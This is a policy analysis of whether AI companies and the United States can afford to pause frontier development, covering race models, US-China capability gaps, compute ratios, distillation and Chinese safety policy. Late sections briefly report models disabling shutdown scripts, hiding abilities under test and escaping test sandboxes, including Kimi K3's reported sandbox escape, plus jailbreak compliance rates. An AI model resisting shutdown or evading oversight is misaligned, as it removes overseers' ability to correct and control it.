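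In each of the models of AI races, a larger lead lets a company be more careful. But a lead helps safety only if the company gives some of it up, so Decker's argument is mostly about when to do that, and he thinks now is far too early. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because an AI would still need people to keep its machines running. He also doesn't expect a sudden explosion in capability, because training each new model takes so much computing power. He compares pausing now with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, which looks silly in hindsight.

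However, an AI that doesn't care about its own survival wouldn't need people. Decker himself mentions that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or trick the great powers into war, though he considers both unlikely. If he is wrong about the three years, a company that follows his advice could pass the danger point without having used its lead.

Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause that waits for a solution would never end. This is a problem for a pause with no other condition for ending. A surgical pause ends when the lead is nearly gone, and Irving's pause ends if nobody follows, whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

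In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) doubts that stopping AI for too long is much of a danger. She thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so useful. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also writes that too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident.

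In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that some temporary bans have become permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Alexander wrote at the time that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without it humanity had more than a 50% chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century. If he was right, a permanent halt would be very harmful.

Grace's argument, however, is about society as a whole. If one company stops for too long, another will usually build AGI instead, so her argument is a weaker reason for a company to stop alone than to campaign for rules that bind everyone.

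### A company six months ahead

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and needs 12 more months of full-speed work to reach AGI. If neither stops, A gets there in month 12 and B in month 18. A is considering stopping for either three or nine months and then returning to full speed.

B might do all its own research and keep going at the same speed whatever A does, or it might depend partly on copying A, for example through distillation. In the second case, suppose B needs six months to reproduce each of A's advances and moves at half speed when it has nothing left to copy.

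| A's stop | A builds AGI | B builds AGI if it keeps going independently | B builds AGI if it depends on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 3 months | Month 15 | Month 18 | Month 21 |
| 9 months | Month 21 | Month 18 | Month 27 |

If B is an independent rival, the three-month stop halves A's lead, but A still reaches AGI first. With the nine-month stop, B gets there first, in month 18. A can't delay AGI beyond that point, so the stop delays it by only six months, and the last three months of the stop add no further delay.

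If B depends on copying, A reaches AGI first in both cases. During the nine-month stop, B catches up in month 6 and then moves slightly ahead through its own work. After A resumes, it overtakes B in month 12 and regains its full six-month lead by the time it reaches AGI.

In the break-even example, A's risk is 20%, B's is 30%, and a good outcome is worth 1 under A and 0.6 under B. Suppose A's risk falls by one percentage point for each month it stops, while B's stays the same. Without a stop, the expected value is 0.80. A three-month stop raises it to 0.83 whether or not B depends on copying. A nine-month stop raises it to 0.89 if B does but lowers it to 0.42 if B doesn't.

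The three-month stop is therefore the safer choice for a company that doesn't know which kind of rival it has. The nine-month stop works only if B is quite dependent on A, because B would still win if it could move at more than 80% of A's speed by itself. Making distillation harder helps the leader keep its lead while it continues development, but it also leads rivals to do more of their own research, so a later stop by the leader might slow them less.

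Timing matters too. If AGI were only one month of work away, B would win during a nine-month stop by A, even at half speed, because B would have only that month of work to do without A's help. A rival's dependence on copying protects the leader much better if the leader stops long before the danger point than if it waits until that point, as a surgical pause requires.

A couldn't use a short conditional pause to find out whether its rival copies its work or advances independently. For the first six months, a rival that copies still has A's earlier work to reproduce, so it advances just as fast as an independent one and slows down only after A's lead is gone.

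## How long could the United States slow down and still lead China?

As with companies, how long a leading country can slow down depends partly on whether its followers copy it or advance by themselves. If Chinese labs would keep their present pace whatever American labs did, a six-month American lead would allow a six-month delay. The United States could wait longer if Chinese labs would slow down without new American models to copy.

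### Three different leads

The United States leads China in model quality and in compute. People usually measure the first lead in months and the second as a ratio. A country could also lead in how widely its companies, government and armed forces use AI.

Lennart Heim explains in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with much less compute can therefore train a model nearly as good as the best, but it will struggle to run that model across a whole economy or to try many research ideas at once.

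A lead in using AI is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what millions of organisations do with the technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, describes a future in which Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones but China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster. The compute ratio is only a rough guide to this lead, because compute limits how much AI each country could run but doesn't determine how well either uses it.

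### How many months behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on. CAISI (2026) later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Three people who follow the competition have also given estimates: Chris McGuire in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), former national security adviser Jake Sullivan in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026), and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency).

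| Source | Date | How far behind Chinese models were |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with an American model from December 2025 |
| McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Sullivan, The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | About 6 months |
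| Wang, Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Some comparisons make the gap look much smaller. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI's model was only a week older than Kimi K3 and Anthropic's only 37 days older, so benchmark scores taken at face value would mean that China had caught up.

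But British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best recent models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). McGuire estimates the gap at about six months. Developers can prepare a model for popular public tests, so the governments' figures are probably more accurate than a comparison of published scores.

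All these figures describe models that outsiders can test, so unreleased models on either side could make the true lead longer or shorter. The lead could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as Washington tightened its controls on chips and American companies cracked down on distillation.

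### The nine-to-one argument

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is in compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, which he considers a lead of several years. He would limit how much compute labs use for research and development while letting them deploy AI as widely as before.

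More compute speeds up research because a lab can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But each increase helps less, since some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this advantage would make its research about 1.9 times faster if their models were equally good.

This is roughly a square-root relationship, so an American lab could slow down a lot without falling behind. It could match the Chinese lab's research speed with 29% of its own compute, running at just over half its maximum speed. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, it would be about 40% faster and still have more than 40% of its compute left for safety and security.

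Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17 times as much compute left for everything else. Parrack thinks the United States could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

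However, having more AI workers or robots may not make up for having less capable models. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander points out that a Chinese lead in robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models became superintelligent first. The same would be true of an American lead in the number of AI workers if China reached superintelligence first.

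Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States down overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and steadier work might have avoided some of those delays. This is possible, but the delays don't show that pacing would save as much time as it takes.

### What could shrink the compute advantage?

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. His figure of 3.5 compares a single American lab with a single Chinese lab. Four Chinese labs of that size working together would have more compute than the leading American lab and could do research slightly faster. If both countries pooled all their compute, the United States' nine-to-one advantage would make its research about three times as fast as China's. But American labs are competitors,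 and antitrust law might keep them from merging their work.

Export controls might also fail, and some restricted chips already get through. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this equipment travels through other countries, and some of it is ordinary servers. But the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost so much on average that many must contain AI chips.

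Chinese companies have also been renting American chips in other countries. A US rule issued in November 2026 restricts this, but Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how enforcement of US chip restrictions would affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly limits chip sales, smuggling and rental, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. If it instead lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China also succeeds in making many more of its own chips.

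If the difference between individual labs changes in proportion, a ratio of 5 would reduce American research speed from 1.9 times Chinese speed to 1.4 times. At a ratio of 3, it would be less than 1.1 times, so an American lab could hardly slow down without falling below Chinese speed.

Strict enforcement may not preserve the advantage either. Under that policy, Rhodium Group projects a ratio of 17 in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only 5 if it grows fast. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that tight controls would push China towards self-sufficiency sooner. Anthropic answers that China began investing heavily in its own chips years before the controls, and that this investment has achieved little in the most advanced parts of the industry.

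Finally, the United States could lose its lead by accident if officials misjudged how long it was. At Parrack's research speeds, an American lab that had fallen three months behind could catch up in a little over three months. But his figure of 1.9 assumes equally good models, and a Chinese lab with better models would also have better AI researchers.

How serious that would be depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Rhodium Group describes an unresolved disagreement over whether AI that builds its own successors would give the first country to have it a decisive lead or would take effect gradually. If the effects are gradual, the United States can correct a mistake, but if the first country gains a decisive lead, falling even a few weeks behind could leave the United States in second place permanently.

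### What followers take from leaders

How long the United States could slow down and still lead depends on how large its gap with China would be if it did slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own talent, data and compute from what they get from the United States. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably contributes a lot and is comparatively easy to prevent.

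Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP. Anthropic attributes more than 28 million of those exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's allegations about its rivals, and nobody has independently checked the counts.

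McGuire says distillation reproduces only part of the training process, so a follower still needs compute for the rest. Distillation also requires access to the model being copied, so an American lab that kept its best models private would give followers less to copy even if its own research continued at full speed.

Published research and open models are easier to use because nobody has to break any rules. A paper can save a follower months of failed experiments. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives every lab in the world a starting point, and its developer can't take it back. But American labs learn from China too, and now use several techniques that *America First* credits to Chinese labs.

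Theft could make the most difference to the American lead. A spy who copied an unreleased model's weights would immediately have the finished system, including abilities no outsider had seen. Parrack warns that American labs are not on course to keep out a determined government. A slowdown could give them time to improve their security, but it would also leave a valuable model in a poorly protected data centre for longer.

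### Would China slow down too?

The history of the gap suggests that Chinese labs depend partly on American ones. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research since 2023, and Chinese labs had learned nothing from it, the gap would have grown by almost six months a year. But SCSP reports that the American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. A later comparison put Kimi K3 five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.

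Copying is only one possible reason. The compute advantage may have been smaller in those years, and AI did less of the research. Chinese labs may also use their compute better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and describes efficiency as the main way labs with little compute stay competitive. But Alexander sees no strong evidence that Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones.

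SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't show how much of China's progress came from distillation. Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, which is some direct evidence of copying. But a lab that only copied other models would have trouble beating them at anything, and Kimi K3 beat them at front-end coding.

*America First* calls its own argument that the United States controls the global pace of AI speculation, and asks for a way to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models, which doesn't yet exist. No one has seen what happens when the leading country stops either, because every frontier model since 2023 has been American and the American pauses so far have been too short and too partial to test this.

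Suppose Chinese labs need six months to copy everything American labs know today, and after that have to do their own research. If American labs need *D* months at full speed to reach AGI, and their research is *v* times as fast as Chinese research, the United States can delay for up to 6 + *D*·(*v* − 1) months and still be first.

| How fast China advances after catching up | Longest delay if AGI is 12 months away | If it is 24 months away |
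|---|---|---|
| As fast as American labs at full speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| By its own research, at a compute ratio of 3 | 7 months | 8 months |
| By its own research, at a compute ratio of 5 | 11 months | 16 months |
| By its own research, at a compute ratio of 9 | 17 months | 28 months |
| By its own research, at a compute ratio of 12 | 20 months | 35 months |

The table uses Parrack's estimates of how compute affects research speed and assumes that each ratio stays constant. It is probably too favorable to the United States in one respect, because a lab that resumed at the last moment would have no margin for error. Chinese labs might also be faster than any single American lab if they pooled their compute.

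### What would particular measures cost?

Most safety rules would take little of this time. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total cost of the rules under discussion closer to 1% of the training cost. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. An American model that could have been 10 times the size of China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

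Under Parrack's square-root relationship, 2% less compute would slow research by about 1%, or less than four days a year. Alexander compares this with selling China the best American chips, which could reduce the US compute advantage to about twofold. For anyone worried mainly about the race, chip exports therefore matter much more than safety tests. But Alexander's estimate covers only testing and disclosure, and pacing would reduce the lead more because it slows research on purpose.

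The AI Futures Project has modelled several such measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers the first three in the table below, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the last.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automatic, 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
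| A 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year |

Anthropic's postponement has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect. Waiting periods do more if a company applies them to successive AI models, since each delay also postpones AI's help with later research.

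All but the cap, which would cause a year's delay, would fit into a six-month lead even if China kept going at full speed. If AGI were 12 months away, the cap's delay would fit at a compute ratio of 9, but not quite at 5.

A longer lead would give the United States more room to slow down. In May 2026, Anthropic put the lead at several months and said that stopping chip smuggling, foreign data-centre access and distillation might extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the United States did nothing, China might end up roughly level with it, and Anthropic expected such a close race to make governments more reluctant to regulate.

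That range comes from a scenario rather than a measurement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. The November rule has made part of the plan policy by restricting the use of American chips in overseas data centres. But the recent estimates of the lead are still six to nine months, well below 12.

### Months of lead and years of safety work

Even a two-year slowdown may be far too short. Lifland believes making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years, and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. A slowdown in the United States alone would therefore not be enough, and China would probably have to slow down too.

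He is answering Amodei, who believes the right choices can make the risk very small and says little about international coordination in his November essay. Parrack asks whether the United States could slow down and still lead China. He doesn't address whether slowing down would make AI safe, so he doesn't settle this disagreement.

By the calculation above, a compute ratio of 9 allows the United States at most 28 months of delay if AGI is two years away. If making superintelligence safe takes ten years, no plausible compute advantage would allow enough delay. A plausible advantage could be enough if safety research goes much faster than Lifland expects, or if people settle for a lower risk, such as the 15% that remained after a 12-month pause in Gan's main example.

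Larsen and Dean also think a year of delay is not enough by itself, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

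## Would a Chinese lead be worse than an American one?

Racing to stay ahead of China makes sense only if a Chinese lead would do serious harm. Amodei gives two reasons to expect such harm in his first essay on pacing, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). One is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The other is that even if they avoided those risks, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In the break-even condition, less careful Chinese developers would raise *rB*, and Chinese domination would lower *vB*.

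### From a lead to domination

Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, says two essays from 2024 did most to spread the fear of domination. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* recommended that democracies gain "robust military superiority". The other was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian regime last indefinitely (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it for safety work if necessary, and then oversee an international safety regime.

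Anthropic makes a similar case in *2028*. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited both, and powerful AI might remove that limit. The company concludes that democracies must lead.

The argument that China would use a lead to dominate other countries, and that this would be worse than an American victory, needs four premises:

- AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, can give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.
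- A lead of months is enough to get that advantage.
- The winner will use it to dominate other countries.
- An authoritarian winner will use it worse than a democratic one.

Mateusz complains that people who favour racing usually assume such premises without examining them separately. This matters because premises that are each likely can be unlikely to all be true. If each of the first three has a 60% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%.

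The table below applies this to the first break-even example, in which the delay is worthwhile unless it shifts more than 12 percentage points of probability to B. The assumed value of a Chinese victory without domination is 0.9. Domination is worth either 0, the same as a catastrophe, or −0.5 for someone who thinks it would be worse than extinction.

| Chance of each of the first three premises | Chance that a Chinese victory leads to domination | Largest shift if domination is worth 0 | Largest shift if it is worth −0.5 |
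|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 22% | 15 points | 12 points |
| 80% | 51% | 9 points | 6 points |
| 100% | 100% | 5 points | 3.5 points |

Even someone who finds each premise 80% likely can accept almost twice as large a shift as someone who is certain of all three.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, China might be able to use AI to attack American infrastructure in a way that American systems couldn't detect or recover from.

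Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built it first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could seriously endanger China's own critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American companies did develop this capability first, but the United States doesn't dominate China as a result. A lead of a few months in today's AI is evidently useful for hacking but far too small to subdue a great power.

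Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that leads in AI are also hard to keep. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But rivals learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and manufacturing experience that are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

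A short lead could matter more if AI speeds up research. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's prediction that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and a two-year lead equals twenty. Arbel and Tokson expect that improvements will become harder to find and that followers will catch up once the followers' own AI starts improving itself. But a follower on the same path would still be six months behind while progress was fastest, and might catch up too late if the leader acted during those months.

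The leader would also have to turn its discoveries into weapons before the lead disappeared. Bauschard points out that a better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and military units. China's manufacturing strength might therefore let it do more with a short lead than the United States could.

Even a large technological advantage might not be decisive. An American-led coalition with far better weapons defeated Iraq's army in about 100 hours of ground fighting in 1991. But as Mateusz notes, the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and, later, Iraq, despite being much stronger each time. AI might make occupation easier by replacing soldiers and police, but the leading country would still have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons, which none of those countries had. Some analysts think superintelligence could find hidden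 submarines or stop every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that AI could attack.

For these reasons, a lead of six to nine months seems unlikely to give either country a decisive advantage unless AI greatly accelerates technological progress. Many people in this debate expect that acceleration, so it would be rash to rule out a decisive advantage.

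### Would the winner use it?

Arbel and Tokson say that AI competition has no finish line, because the side that is behind can keep developing AI. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it gave in. They think policymakers who talk about winning should admit this.

Anthropic also expects a continuing contest with no finish line, so its case for a lead is more modest than Aschenbrenner's. If the United States builds AGI first and leaves China alone, China will probably build it later. An American lead would then give democracies time to prepare defences and negotiate, but it wouldn't stop the party from getting AGI. To do that, the United States would have to use its advantage in a way that few advocates of racing describe. Mateusz finds that most of them recommend getting powerful AI first and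 go no further. He names Amodei as a partial exception, because Amodei wants the coalition to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy.

We can only guess whether Beijing would use a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found that the Communist Party was mostly interested in particular applications of AI and hadn't taken a clear position on seeking such an advantage. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no obvious sign, at least in public, that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as writing that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

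This is evidence about how hard China is trying to build AGI, and so about how likely it is to take the lead. It's much weaker evidence about what China would do with a lead. A government that isn't seeking world domination today, whether Chinese or American, might change its mind if domination became easy.

### Would China use it worse?

The strongest evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would misuse AI comes from its conduct inside China. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities on a scale that people alone couldn't manage. Better AI would make this repression cheaper and more thorough.

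The Chinese Communist Party doesn't need to build AGI first to use it for repression at home. It could still read every citizen's messages with a model six months behind the best one. If the United States delays AGI for six months and China overtakes it, people in Xinjiang may be no worse off than if China had come second. An American lead protects people abroad more directly, especially in Taiwan, because a government usually needs a military advantage over its opponent to attack. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

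The best reason to prefer an American victory is that voters, courts, Congress and the press can restrain an American government, while Chinese citizens have no comparable way to restrain the Communist Party. A company can also refuse the American government, as Anthropic did when it gave up its Pentagon contract. A Chinese company that refused the army would probably lose much more.

### The American government in office

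These restraints take time to work, and there may not be much time before AGI arrives. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, during President Trump's term. If Anthropic is right, the choice is between Xi's government and Trump's, and America's long democratic record matters only to the extent that its institutions can restrain the sitting president.

Soon after returning to office, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Arbel and Tokson write that the administration's AI Action Plan then made dominance in a global race its primary goal. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

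Rendall and colleagues conclude that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They say Aschenbrenner's plan assumed the American government would use its lead to set up a safety regime. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The White House did briefly ban two of Anthropic's models in June and later agreed to a dialogue with China, but neither step suggests that the government would give up much of its lead for safety.

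A less trustworthy American government makes delay more attractive. If a good outcome under A is worth 0.8 instead of 1, and a good outcome under B is still worth 0.6, the limit in the first example rises from 12 points to 17. Someone could think a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one and also think the gap has narrowed since 2024.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Amodei also fears a Chinese lead because China might lose control of its AI. Bauschard accuses him of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obediently conquer the world. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei treats domination as the danger that remains if China keeps control. Still, the more likely China is to lose control of its AI, the less likely it is to dominate anyone with it.

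Chinese officials have written about loss of control for at least two years. The Straits Times reports most of the following steps:

| Date | What Chinese authorities did |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Published a safety framework warning that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Warned in a second version of a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle |
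| May 2026 | Issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should have the final say |
| July 2026 | President Xi said AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Published a third version of the framework |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open models. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" and said its aims include humanity's long-term survival.

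The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can predict or control. Amodei worries about the same dangers. But the framework makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", and it isn't binding. In an interview published as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies.

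Chinese developers' practices are less reassuring. Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that when it used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards any user can remove.

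These figures come from an American competitor and an American agency, but bias alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 94% versus 8%. However, the figures mostly measure how well a company prevents misuse. A model that refuses to help a terrorist could still act against its developer's intentions, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the British government's testing sandbox in August.

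The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades also suggest that a company's nationality is a poor guide to how cautious it is. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored far worse than Anthropic, but so did xAI, which is American. All three scored so poorly that none seems much safer than the others.

On this evidence, the leading Chinese companies are probably less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though nobody knows how much that changes the risk of losing control. In the first break-even example, making B as careful as A would raise the limit only from 12 points to 14, and raising B's risk of losing control from 30% to 50% would lower it to 9. In that example, most of the case against a Chinese victory comes from what China would do with AI it controls.

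Outside monitoring might become another difference between the countries. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies and that China hasn't proposed this. China's standards do let developers commission outside safety assessments.

### What Beijing hears when Americans call for a slowdown

Chinese commentators see the American demand for a slowdown as an attempt to stay ahead. The state newspaper *Global Times* interviewed several of them in September for an article by Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said American companies were nervous about fast-improving Chinese models. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies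 whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage.

They have some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that his proposed restrictions would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A plan that slows the United States a little and China a lot would be bad for Beijing even if Amodei's fears are sincere. Anthropic has since postponed the training of its next model, so Ma was wrong that no company would slow down, but six weeks is too short to prove much to a sceptic in Beijing.

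Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, told Qi that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat others. His point applies to Beijing too. Distrust on both sides can keep a race going even if neither side wants to dominate.

The Chinese foreign ministry has been more open to the subject than these commentators. Asked about the American calls, spokesman Guo Jiakun said the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and said no country or company could solve the problem alone.

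Government advisers don't seem to be moving towards a slowdown, though. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wants rules that make AI trustworthy without holding it back, a view much closer to Trump's than to Amodei's.

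### What if China sees an American advantage coming?

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and improve the chances of productive talks on safety. Bauschard thinks China could see that advantage as a reason to act while it still can. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

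Both views could be right at different times. China might not dare to attack once the United States had a decisive advantage. The dangerous period would come before that, when China could see the advantage coming and still had the means to stop it. *The Manhattan Trap* identified this problem, and a policy of widening the lead as fast as possible leads directly to it.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start such a war soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extraordinarily risky. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because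 it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

War could also start by mistake. Neither side can count AI capabilities the way it can count missiles, so each might think it would win. AI could give leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike might hand launch decisions to a machine.

Suppose a nuclear war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. If a delay made nuclear war one percentage point less likely, the limit in the first break-even example would rise from 12 points to 14. A delay that everyone could verify might reduce the risk of war by showing China that no decisive advantage was close. But if the delay let China get ahead, the United States would have less and less time to act before China gained a decisive advantage. If that made nuclear war one point more likely, the limit would fall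 to 10.

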